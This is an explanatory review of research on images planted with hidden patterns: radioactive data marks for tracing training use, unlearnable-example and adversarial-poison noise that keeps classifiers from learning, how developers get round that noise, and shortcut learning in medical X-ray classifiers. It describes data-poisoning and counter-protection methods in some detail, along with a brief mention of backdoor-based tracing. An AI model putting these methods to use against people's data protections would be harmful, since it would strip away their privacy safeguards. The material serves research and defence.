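People plant patterns to prove that a developer trained on their images, to make their images useless for training, or to make an object easier for a machine to recognise. Because they know exactly what they added, they can test what a network does with it, whereas researchers often have to guess what traces cameras and scanners have left in images by accident.

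### Marking images to trace their use

An ordinary watermark does not work for tracing. Training a classifier tends to discard any pattern that does not help predict the label, so the watermark leaves no usable trace in the weights. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, therefore gave each class its own mark, which makes the mark predictive:

1. Take a trained network and draw a random direction u for each class in the space of its last-layer activations.
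2. Adjust the pixels of each image to be marked so that its activations move along the direction for its class. Penalise large changes to the pixels or the activations, and simulate random crops so that the mark survives augmentation.
3. Release the images with their correct labels.

The typical change is about 2 brightness levels out of 255, which people cannot see.

If a classifier trained on marked images, the list of weights w with which its last layer scores a class should point slightly towards that class's u. The test measures this with the cosine similarity:

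cos(u, w) = u · w / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

If the classifier never saw the marks, u is a random direction unrelated to w. The cosine then averages 0 and has a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of activations. A ResNet-18 has 512, so the standard deviation is 0.044. One class rarely provides enough evidence, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Averaging over all of them would reduce the standard deviation to 0.0014, so an average cosine of 0.006 would be more than four standard deviations from zero. Instead of averaging, Sablayrolles and colleagues combined the classes with Fisher's method, a standard way of merging separate tests. This gives a p-value, the probability that a model that never saw the marks would match them at least this well by chance.

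A new network arranges its activations differently from the network used for marking, so the researchers first used unmarked images to fit a linear map between the two sets of activations.

When only 1% of the ImageNet training images were marked, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴ for a new ResNet-18, whose accuracy barely changed. The test also worked on other network designs, although the evidence at 1% was weaker for a VGG-16 (p of about 0.007). For two public networks trained without marked images, the p-values were an unremarkable 0.15 and 0.51.

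Someone who cannot inspect the weights can check whether the model has a lower loss on marked images than on unmarked ones, but this test needed about 20% of the training set to be marked. If the model returns full class probabilities, it is better to train a copy on its outputs and test the copy. This method detected the marks with a p-value below 0.001 when 2% of the images were marked.

Sablayrolles and colleagues assumed that the developer does nothing special to counter the marks. They expected that a developer could find the marking directions by analyzing the activations, and then remove them. The p-value also means little unless the owner fixed the directions before examining the model, because anyone who tries enough random directions will find some that match.

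### Later tracing methods

The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes several successors. One plants a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a chosen response, so the owner only has to query the suspected model. Newer versions keep the correct labels, and one is designed for medical images. Another method, dataset inference, looks in a model's behaviour for signs of a particular dataset, without adding any mark. It can be used for images already public, but the evidence is more open to dispute.

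The survey classes all of these as tested only on benchmarks. Real training sets mix licensed, scraped and duplicated images, so a developer may have trained a model on a picture without taking it from the owner's collection. An owner who keeps the mark secret makes it harder to remove, but a court would need evidence that a neutral party can check.

The idea also works outside images. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that a language model fine-tuned on another model's watermarked text carries a detectable trace of the watermark.

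### Noise that leaves little to learn

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) was meant to let people post photographs that nobody could usefully train on. The researchers made error-minimising noise by running PGD in reverse, so that each step lowers the loss for the correct label and makes the image easier to classify. They trained a source network for a few steps on the noisy images, adjusted the noise to lower the loss further, and repeated this until the network made almost no errors. By then the noise alone was enough to predict the label. A new network trained on these images can reach a very low loss by using the noise, and training then hardly changes its weights in response to the picture itself.

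The measure of success is low accuracy on ordinary test images. With changes of at most 8 brightness levels, a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.8% to 19.9% when each image had its own noise, and to 16.4% when all images in a class shared one pattern. On 100 ImageNet classes, shared patterns reduced accuracy from 76.5% to 2.7%.

This protection mostly keeps the owner's images from improving a model, and does little damage to a model that has other data. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 images each had their own noise, the network reached 86.9% accuracy, 2.6 points above the 84.3% it reached when trained on only the clean 20%.

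The most obvious use is protecting photographs of faces. Huang and colleagues protected the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a collection. A network trained on the whole collection recognised those 50 in only 16% of new photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it was still good at deciding whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned from everyone else's photographs how to compare faces. Protecting only one's own photographs therefore does little against a system that works by comparing faces.

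### Adversarial perturbations as protection

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used ordinary adversarial perturbations instead. They trained a network on clean images, altered each image to make that network less likely to classify it correctly, and released the altered images with their original labels.

Unlike in the relabelling experiment, a dog image pushed towards "cat" keeps the label "dog", so a new network learns to associate invisible cat patterns with dogs and then calls ordinary cats dogs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers gave each altered image the label it had been pushed towards, accuracy rose to 75.69%.

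On ImageNet, pushing images away from their own class reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 36.6%, while pushing every image of a class towards the same wrong class reduced it to 1.5%. Fowl and colleagues think the first attack sends too many images towards the same few classes, so the added patterns do not distinguish the original classes well.

Huang and colleagues had tried adversarial noise made separately for each image, and networks still learned well. They used 20 steps of PGD, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps and also simulated data augmentation while making the noise. This probably explains why their results differed.

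Fowl and colleagues also tested Wallace's suggestion that training on relabelled images mainly copies the source network. They used their CIFAR-10 network to label photographs of house numbers and trained a new network on those labels. The new network did not reach comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the source network's labels alone were not enough. This control is limited because pictures of digits may activate only a few of the features the source network uses for animals and vehicles.

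### Why the noise is easy to learn

Both methods add noise that is close to linearly separable by class, although one aims to make images easier to classify and the other harder. Weighted sums of pixel values are therefore almost enough to sort the noise by class. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, subtracted the original images from the protected ones and trained a linear classifier on the noise. It fitted 100% of the error-minimising noise and between 91.5% and 100% of the adversarial perturbations. A linear classifier trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fitted only 49.9% of them.

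To test whether this property is enough to protect images, Yu and colleagues made separable noise without using any photographs or trained networks. For each CIFAR-10 image, they drew a small grid of random numbers centred on a point chosen for the image's class, enlarged each number into a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and cropped the result to fit. They then scaled the noise down so that it typically changed a pixel by 6 brightness levels. A ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise had a test accuracy of 13.5%. The noise took less than three seconds to make, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise.

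The noise needs to be in blocks because a coarse pattern still looks much the same after a small shift. When every pixel had its own random number, the usual random cropping and flipping made the noise ineffective, and test accuracy remained high.

Linear separability is sufficient here but not necessary. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) tested autoregressive noise, in which a rule for each class computes every value from its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.6% of this noise, less than it fitted of the clean images, but a ResNet-18 trained on the protected images reached only 13.8% test accuracy. A small convolutional network can separate this noise easily. The noise therefore has to be simple for the kind of network that trains on it, and a linear classifier is only a rough test of that.

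Separability can also make the protection detectable. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports that a linear network fits at most 46.5% of clean CIFAR-10, so a much better fit on a collection of scraped photographs would suggest that they had been protected.

### Training on protected images anyway

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared two ways of getting around the protection, adversarial training and projection. Projection starts by training a linear classifier on the protected images. The classifier's weights often resemble the planted patterns, so the researchers removed the part of every image that lies along those weights and trained on the remainder. For CIFAR-10, this removes only 10 of the 3,072 dimensions. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

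| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per image | 24.6% | 85.6% | 65.2% |
| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per class | 14.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 8.0% | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 25.8% | 86.2% | 88.0% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
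| One strongly altered pixel per class | 15.4% | 11.8% | 87.9% |

Adversarial training works because the attack used in training can cancel the planted pattern. If the pattern shifts each pixel value by 8 levels and the attack can shift it back by 8, the pattern doesn't help the classifier, as in the linear case described earlier. Visible content with larger differences remains useful. The attack can't cancel the single altered pixel because that pixel's change is far larger than the attack's limit.

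*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced noise that keeps the loss low even during adversarial training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues soon overcame this protection by changing the settings of adversarial training. They reached 87.1% accuracy on images protected this way, compared with 26.9% from ordinary training. But adversarial training requires extra computation and reduces accuracy. Fowl and colleagues cited a drop from 76.1% to 47.9% for a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet.

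JPEG compression takes much less computation. *Shield* (2018) used it against attacks on trained classifiers, on the grounds that such attacks add high-frequency content, which JPEG rounds most coarsely. The same reasoning suggests that JPEG should remove some planted patterns, especially fine ones, and leave others. At medium quality, JPEG usually rounds the average brightness of each 8-by-8 pixel block in steps of 16 and the finest pattern in steps of 99.

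- A shift of 6 levels across the whole block has a strength of 48. That is three full steps, so it survives.
- A chessboard pattern of 6 levels up and down has a strength of about 39 at the finest frequency. That is less than half a step, so in a smooth part of the picture JPEG rounds it to 0.

By this calculation, noise built from large blocks should survive moderate compression much better than noise that varies from pixel to pixel. But other processing can remove coarse patterns. For instance, Zhang and colleagues note that converting images to greyscale weakened early unlearnable examples.

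Blurring is less effective than compression. Fowl and colleagues reached only 11.9% by smoothing images that carried their perturbations. One likely reason is that smoothing only makes a fine pattern fainter, so a network can still learn it, whereas the rounding in compression can erase it completely. The order of compression and perturbation also matters. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) finds that perturbations of the same size are more likely to fool a classifier when the attacker adds them to an already compressed image.

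Even without a countermeasure, a network with low test accuracy may still have learned something from the protected pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on protected images and retrained only the last layer, using 5,000 clean photographs. The best network trained on images with adversarial perturbations reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for a network with random weights. With one error-minimising pattern per class, the best reached only 34.1%. This matters for privacy, but retraining the last layer isn't a practical way round the protection, because a network trained from scratch on 5,000 clean images reached 82.3% in Fowl and colleagues' experiments.

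The August 2026 survey lists 48 methods for protecting images from training, including 15 aimed at image generators. It reports that only three were evaluated outside the researchers' own laboratory set-up, and only one of those concerns classifiers. Developers now often start from a pretrained network, which already has good features and depends less on the new images. The owner has to choose the noise before releasing a picture and can't revise it later, while a developer can keep trying new countermeasures. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much extra data and computation the protection forces a developer to use, instead of asking whether it prevents training altogether. That seems a more realistic goal, given how well adversarial training does in the table.

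### Patterns that help recognition

In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) considered cases where people control the object a machine has to recognise. For example, an airfield operator can decide what a landing pad looks like. The researchers optimised the appearance of objects so that vision models would detect or classify them confidently.

Helpful patterns and error-minimising noise both change the input to lower the loss for the correct label. Error-minimising noise is present only in the training images, so a network that relies on it makes errors on later photographs. Relying on a helpful pattern improves the result because the pattern is on the object when the network classifies it. The pattern does not have to be invisible, since people may see a patch clearly without connecting it with a landing pad.

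Salman and colleagues tested the approach on standard benchmarks, in simulated robotics and on real objects, and report better accuracy and robustness. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes how patches on landing pads made drone landings more reliable. The approach succeeds if it leads to more correct detections, especially in poor conditions. Dirt or damage could spoil a patch, and a patch optimised for one model might help a different model less. Someone could also put the patch on the wrong object. The August 2026 survey covers only patterns that protect images or establish where they came from, so it doesn't show how far this approach has developed since.

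### Planted patterns compared with natural ones

In the protection experiments, the visible content and labels stay the same, and adding a faint pattern is enough to keep a network from learning well from pictures that would otherwise have given it about 94% accuracy. This controlled comparison shows that a network can come to depend on an invisible pattern even when visible features would have worked.

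The timing fits the earlier evidence on the order of learning. When Huang and colleagues gave each class its own random noise, the network first learned something useful from the pictures and came to rely on the noise only after about 15 passes through the data. A developer could avoid this by stopping training early. Error-minimising noise was effective throughout training, presumably because it was optimised to be easy to learn.

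These experiments do not show that ordinary photographs contain patterns as strong as the planted ones. Planted patterns are highly available by design, meaning easy for the network to extract, and they appear in every training image of a class. A linear classifier can sort most kinds of planted noise almost perfectly but fits only about half of the clean CIFAR-10 images, so no linear pattern in those photographs, visible or invisible, is nearly as reliable as the planted ones. Patterns that only a deep network can detect might be stronger, but these experiments do not measure them.

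Marked data has a more moderate effect, because most of the training images carry no mark. Sablayrolles and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network on a dataset in which half the images were marked. The new weights for each class still had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with those learned from unmarked images. Networks also relied more on the mark for classes that were hard to recognise. A planted pattern seems to matter most when the other features are weak or when every image contains it.

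Fowl and colleagues' perturbations are closer to natural patterns because they come from a network trained on ordinary photographs. But the attack strengthens these patterns in every image, and its effect depends heavily on how much it can change the pixels. Test accuracy fell to 6.25% when pixel values could change by up to 8 brightness levels, but only to 40.1% when the limit was 4.

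## What relying on non-semantic features gains and costs

A classifier that uses every predictive pattern is usually more accurate on images like those it trained on, but often less accurate when conditions change. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, April 2026) measured both effects on medical images.

### Clean and corrupted medical images

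The five datasets come from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images for testing classifiers. They contain tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound images (BreastMNIST). For each dataset, the researchers trained three networks of the same convolutional design:

- The base network had normal training, so it could use all features.
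- The robust network had adversarial training with a limit of 4 brightness levels, so it relied mainly on robust features.
- The non-robust network trained only on relabelled adversarial images.

They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, because some classes are much more common than others.

The non-robust network reached 59.2% accuracy on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. The second figure is only about two points below the robust network's 83.7%, but it may overstate the value of non-robust features. The researchers used random labels instead of the stricter shifted labels, and random labels let some visible features leak in.

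The researchers then tested the networks on copies of the test images with blur, noise, altered contrast, JPEG compression and other corruptions. The table compares the robust and base networks on two of the datasets.

| Test images | Mainly robust features | All features |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, clean | 76.1% | 88.6% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 45.8% | 24.9% |
| OctMNIST, clean | 72.6% | 82.9% |
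| OctMNIST, corrupted | 60.9% | 27.7% |

Using all features raises accuracy by 12.5 points on clean PathMNIST images and lowers it by 20.9 on corrupted ones. The base network would therefore be more accurate overall if fewer than about 37% of images were corrupted to this degree. For OctMNIST, the threshold is about 24%.

Across the five datasets, discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points. On most of them, it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where the robust network was not the best on corrupted images and the non-robust network still did well. One possible explanation is that visible features leaked into the non-robust network's training set.

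Mouton and colleagues attribute the losses on corrupted images to non-robust features. This is plausible, because the non-robust networks mostly had similar losses. But adversarial training also exposes a network to many slightly altered images, which could help it handle noise and blur regardless of which features it uses. The researchers did not train a base network with corrupted images, and they acknowledge that doing so might narrow the gap.

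The study used only one network design and images of 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than the images doctors use. Its corruptions were also artificial, so it doesn't show what happens when the images come from a different hospital.

### X-rays from another hospital

Moving a classifier to another hospital can change the patients, the equipment and the way people label the images all at once. In an early test, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. It had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

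Much of the network's AUC of 0.931 seems to come from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using no information about the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Another network identified an X-ray's hospital system with more than 99.9% accuracy.

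In a controlled follow-up experiment, Zech and colleagues made training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia, and changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospital systems. When the pneumonia rate was 5% in both systems, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from those systems. When the rate was 9% in one and 1% in the other, its accuracy improved on X-rays from those systems but not on those from Indiana. A network can thus gain accuracy by recognising the hospital, but lose that gain at other hospitals. Some of the cues were visible, such as the markers that technicians place on X-rays to show left and right. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.

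Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, tried to estimate such losses without data from a second hospital. They shuffled the pixels of every image differently on each pass through the data. This destroys all shapes and textures and leaves only the number of pixels of each brightness. They trained a second network on the shuffled images and calculated

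estimated external AUC = ordinary AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

For X-rays from a Boston hospital, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.85 and the shuffled one 0.63, which gives an estimate of about 0.72 for the ordinary network's AUC on X-rays from elsewhere. Its actual AUC on Stanford X-rays was 0.73. Across 13 datasets, including heart recordings and written notes, the average AUC was 0.87 on data from the original source and 0.68 on data from elsewhere. The average estimate for data from elsewhere was 0.64.

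The formula assumes that brightness counts contain no medical information, although fluid in the lungs, for example, makes an X-ray brighter. It also assumes that the ordinary network relies on these counts as much as a network trained on shuffled data has to. But networks trained on shuffled data had an average AUC of only 0.52 on shuffled data from other sources, so what they had learned was mostly specific to the source of their training data.

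Two recent studies differ on how large the losses are. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of convolutional network on each of four public X-ray collections and tested them on the other three. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays, then tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi.

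| Study and network | Move | AUC on familiar X-rays | AUC after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafferty and Rajan, DenseNet-161 | NIH to Stanford | 0.921 | 0.516 |
| Chapagai and colleagues, DenseNet-121 | NIH to Stanford | 0.857 | 0.824 |
| Chapagai and colleagues, DenseNet-121 | NIH to Hanoi | 0.829 | 0.893 |

Both studies moved a similar network between the same two hospitals, but one found performance close to guessing and the other found hardly any loss. The change of hospital alone cannot explain this difference. The studies covered different diseases and prepared their training data differently. Chapagai and colleagues also tested against labels that several radiologists agreed on, while Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software extracted from written reports. Better labels probably also explain why the network seemed to improve in Hanoi.

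A network with a good AUC can still miss most cases of a disease, because AUC measures only how well the network ranks patients. Diagnosis also requires a threshold above which the network reports a disease. With thresholds chosen on NIH images, Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet found 42.4% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although its AUC for oedema at Stanford was 0.83. Resetting the thresholds using local images could fix much of this problem without changing the features the network uses.

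A drop in performance at a new hospital is also weak evidence that a network relies on invisible patterns, because relying on visible ones can cause the same drop. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network for detecting collapsed lungs that had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays showing a chest drain and 0.770 on those without one. A drain is easy to see, but doctors insert it after diagnosing the collapse.

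Images from a new source can also be easier to classify. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), every method scored higher on X-rays from an outside hospital than on the internal test set. The outside set had only 79 images and a different mix of conditions, so the organisers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the result.

### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

If some of the best predictors are fragile, a classifier that avoids them should be less accurate. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for the dataset in the earlier worked example, where thousands of faint pixel shifts predict the class better than one robust number. The argument is short:

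1. In 5% of untouched images, the robust number points to the wrong class. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes errors on only 1% of all images, so it must get at least 80% of these difficult images right by following the pixel shifts.
2. In the other 95%, the robust number is correct. The attack reverses the pixel shifts, so these images now look just like difficult images from the opposite class.
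3. The classifier follows the pixel shifts in at least 80% of them and gives the wrong answer. It can be right on at most 20% of the 95%, or 19% of all images.

The proof does not establish that photographs have the same structure.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that accuracy and robustness do not have to conflict. They measured how far each CIFAR-10 test image was from the nearest training image of a different class. Even the closest pair differed by about 56 brightness levels in at least one pixel value, seven times the usual attack limit of 8. Classes in the other three datasets were also well separated, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images.

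If all possible images of different classes are more than 16 levels apart by this measure, an image that an attacker has moved by up to 8 levels is still closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that always chose the nearest class would then be perfectly accurate and robust to such changes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods rather than from the images.

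The proof is sound, but the measurements support its assumption less well than they seem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two images are far apart. Among 50,000 images drawn from Tsipras and colleagues' dataset, even the closest pair from different classes would probably differ by more than 30 times the size of the attack, so that dataset would easily pass the same test. Yet no classifier for it can be both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the available images, not every image that could occur. They also built trial networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets.

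*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a counter-example in which one classifier is both accurate and robust. Each input is +1 or −1 and matches the class 51% of the time. With 30,000 inputs, the sign of their sum gives the right class about 99.97% of the time. An attack that changes each input by up to 0.5 can shift the sum by 15,000, but the sum is on average only 600 from zero. A classifier that first rounds every input back to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and loses no accuracy. A classifier that only computes weighted sums cannot round its inputs, so it still has to trade accuracy for robustness. The rounding classifier is more complex but uses the same weak signals, so a classifier can use a pattern robustly even if the pattern means nothing to people.

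The extra complexity can mean far more computation. In another of Nakkiran's examples, one faint number in the input gives the label directly, while the rest of the input determines it only through an extremely long calculation. An ordinary classifier reads the faint number, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to do the whole calculation.

Ilyas and colleagues describe another case where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training does not find it. One feature separates the classes perfectly with a wide margin, and a second, fragile feature also predicts the label. Ordinary training produces a classifier that uses both features, which makes it fragile without making it more accurate. Adversarial training produces one that does not use the second feature.

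These examples show that the conflict is not inevitable for every dataset, but it still occurs in real networks. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images but only 83.5% of test images, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary network. The problem was therefore generalizing to new images. Adding dropout narrowed the gap. On photographed house numbers, it raised one robust method's accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack and from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images, where the best ordinary network reached 96.7%.

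*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new images, and it emphasizes the amount of training data. Robust models were still less accurate on clean images in Bunzel's 2026 comparison.

### Explanations that people can follow

Relying on non-semantic features also makes a classifier's decisions harder to explain. If a network recognises a cat partly by a pattern people can't see, an explanation that mentions only the ears is easy to follow but incomplete, and adding the pattern makes it more accurate but harder to understand. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that people can't expect explanations to be both meaningful to them and faithful to the model while it relies on such features.

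Saliency maps colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Mouton and colleagues compared maps for a CT slice of a kidney before and after an adversarial change. A robust network's map stayed on the relevant anatomy, while an ordinary network's map looked almost like noise and changed considerably. Tsipras and colleagues had also found that maps from adversarially trained networks more closely match what people see.

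A map can look sensible even when the network's report is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly their networks' maps concentrated on the chest rather than on the background or edges of the X-ray. The DenseNet's maps were about equally concentrated whether or not the reported disease was present. At the NIH, this measure was no better than chance at separating correct reports from false alarms (AUC 0.484), while the network's own confidence reached 0.646. Adding the maps to a confidence-based check improved its AUC by at most 0.011 at any hospital.

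In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's positive reports were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%. A map shows only where the evidence is, so faint scanner noise over the lungs could produce the same map as pneumonia, although the study did not test whether this happened.

### Removing imperceptible cues

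Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, proposed training networks to use only cues that people can perceive. They tested this on real and computer-generated faces. Before training, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps edges.

The network trained on filtered images was 98.57% accurate, compared with 99.97% for the ordinary one. That is about one error in 70 images instead of one in 3,300. The ordinary network did no better than guessing on filtered images. This suggests that it depended heavily on fine detail, though the filtered images were also unlike those it was trained on.

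The filtered network's maps highlighted things like mismatched earrings and odd teeth. 82% of the 84 participants more often chose these maps as closer to their own reasons for thinking a face was fake. This measures agreement with the participants, and the study did not check whether the maps helped them identify more fakes. Another test gives better evidence that these maps reflected what the network used. Removing the 20% of pixels that its map ranked highest reduced its accuracy almost to chance. Removing the ordinary network's highest-ranked 20% left its accuracy at about 99%, while removing a random 20% reduced it to chance. The ordinary network seems to have used a faint pattern across the whole image, which a map of important regions cannot show.

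Removing imperceptible cues lowers performance less when visible cues can replace more of them. The drop was 1.4 points for the faces, whereas adversarial training lowered performance by 12.5 points on PathMNIST. A filter can also remove detail that doctors need. Rafferty and Rajan note that reducing the resolution of X-rays can hide small nodules and fine markings in the lungs. Mouton and colleagues leave open whether doctors would prefer a more accurate network or one that is easier to understand and less affected by change.

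Discouraging a shortcut can also improve accuracy. *RoentMod* (2025) used a generative model to add one disease at a time to real X-rays, then trained a diagnostic network on the real and edited images. Compared with a network trained only on real X-rays, it relied less on shortcuts and was generally more accurate, including on images from other hospitals. But because each edit added only one disease, the network also learned to underestimate the chance of a second disease.

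## Deciding which non-semantic features to trust

People cannot judge an invisible pattern the way they can judge whether ears are a sensible sign of a cat. High test accuracy is not enough to justify trusting a pattern either, because the pattern can work on the test images and fail on images from another hospital. Much of the debate over adversarial examples has treated such patterns as either real information about the class or noise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that some of them could belong to a third category, artefacts.

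### Artefacts

An artefact is a systematic pattern that the world and an instrument or processing method produce together. One of Buckner's examples is lens flare. A flare indicates the light source's position and brightness, but its shape and colour come partly from the lens. A person who knew nothing about lenses could mistake it for an object in the scene.

The Doppler effect can mislead in a similar way. If a train passes at 30 metres per second while its horn sounds a steady 400 hertz (vibrations per second), a person beside the track hears about 438 hertz as the train approaches and 368 as it moves away. They would think the horn had changed its note unless they knew the cause, in which case they could calculate the train's speed from the two pitches.

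The Gibbs phenomenon, an example closer to image processing, occurs when a sum of smooth waves is used to approximate a sudden jump, as in a Fourier transform. If a signal jumps from −1 to +1, the sum of the first five waves overshoots to 1.18 just after the jump. With 125 waves the peak is still 1.18, but it is 25 times closer to the jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, but its peak is 18% above the signal's true height. Sharp frequency cut-offs, like those in the filtering experiments, leave similar ripples beside the edges in photographs, and a network trained on the filtered images could learn to use the ripples.

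The checkerboard patterns of early image generators came from the spacing used when enlarging an image. The researchers who traced this cause also found that they could reduce the patterns by having the generator repeat each value before applying the filter. An even row of 1s then stays even. For example, if the filter's weights add up to 3, every value away from the ends becomes 3. Once people understood the cause, they could remove the pattern or use it as a sign that a picture was generated.

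The word "artefact" is hard to define, as Buckner acknowledges. If it means an unwanted pattern, the same flare is an artefact in a survey photograph but not in a film whose director added it for effect. A pattern that only some observers can perceive is not necessarily an artefact either. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, and plumage that looks dull to people may look vivid to them. The contrast they see depends on their eyes, but the difference in reflected light is real. A developer therefore learns little from the label "artefact" alone. Knowing how the pattern arises is more useful because it indicates when the pattern will stop working.

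### Why past success is not enough

Buckner connects this problem with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Something is grue if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But hardly anyone expects emeralds to be blue after that date.

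Grue's definition combines two colors and a date, but this doesn't justify preferring green, because green can be defined the same way. Something is bleen if it is blue before the date or green after it. A person who grew up with the words grue and bleen could define green as "grue before the date or bleen after it", and would think green was the artificial one. Goodman concluded that people prefer green only because it is established in their habits of classifying things, which could be a historical accident.

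Nakkiran's artificial feature has the same structure, since we could not distinguish it from furriness by testing on images from the data. The pneumonia network that gained accuracy by recognising hospitals is a practical example.

The philosopher W. V. Quine answered Goodman in 1969 by appealing to evolution. People find green things similar because noticing that similarity helped their ancestors survive. This gives people some, but not conclusive, reason to trust the groupings that come naturally to them. Quine also expected sciences to gradually abandon intuitive similarity as they matured, and to keep the properties their best-confirmed theories needed.

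Evolution gives us no such reason to trust a pattern with an amplitude of two brightness levels, but that is not evidence against the pattern. Buckner therefore thinks neural networks could offer science a different starting point from the human sense of similarity. His main example is protein folding, where the first version of the AlphaFold program beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. He speculates that such networks rely on complex patterns spread along the whole protein, which might resemble non-robust features. If using these patterns improved prediction and control, Quine's own reasoning would support it.

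"Non-robust" and "incomprehensible to humans" mean different things, as the tinted CIFAR-10 images showed, but Buckner treats them as the same. Quine's argument depends on what people naturally notice, so it doesn't support trusting a non-semantic feature, even a robust one.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, asks whether networks trained for prediction learn the same concepts as people. If they did, people might also form their concepts by solving prediction problems, rather than through an innate ability to find natural groups. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people do not use, such as a texture typical of sweaters. He speculates that the useful concepts people do not use outnumber the ones they do. His evidence for the non-human concepts comes largely from the relabelling experiments, so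 it applies mainly to supervised networks.

### Whether people can perceive the patterns

Buckner's argument matters less if people can learn to see the features that networks use. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that had fooled a network and asked them to guess the network's label. Many of the images were abstract patterns or coloured static that a network had confidently labelled as objects, and only a minority were photographs with invisible changes.

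The researchers emphasised how many participants did better than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% did. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* criticises this measure, because two matches in 48 trials were enough to count as agreement. By its calculation, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted too. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* instead averages how often people chose the network's label:

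| Images and choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, 8 images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, 9 labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, 2 labels | 73.5% | 50% |
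| Altered 3D objects, 2 labels | 59.6% | 50% |

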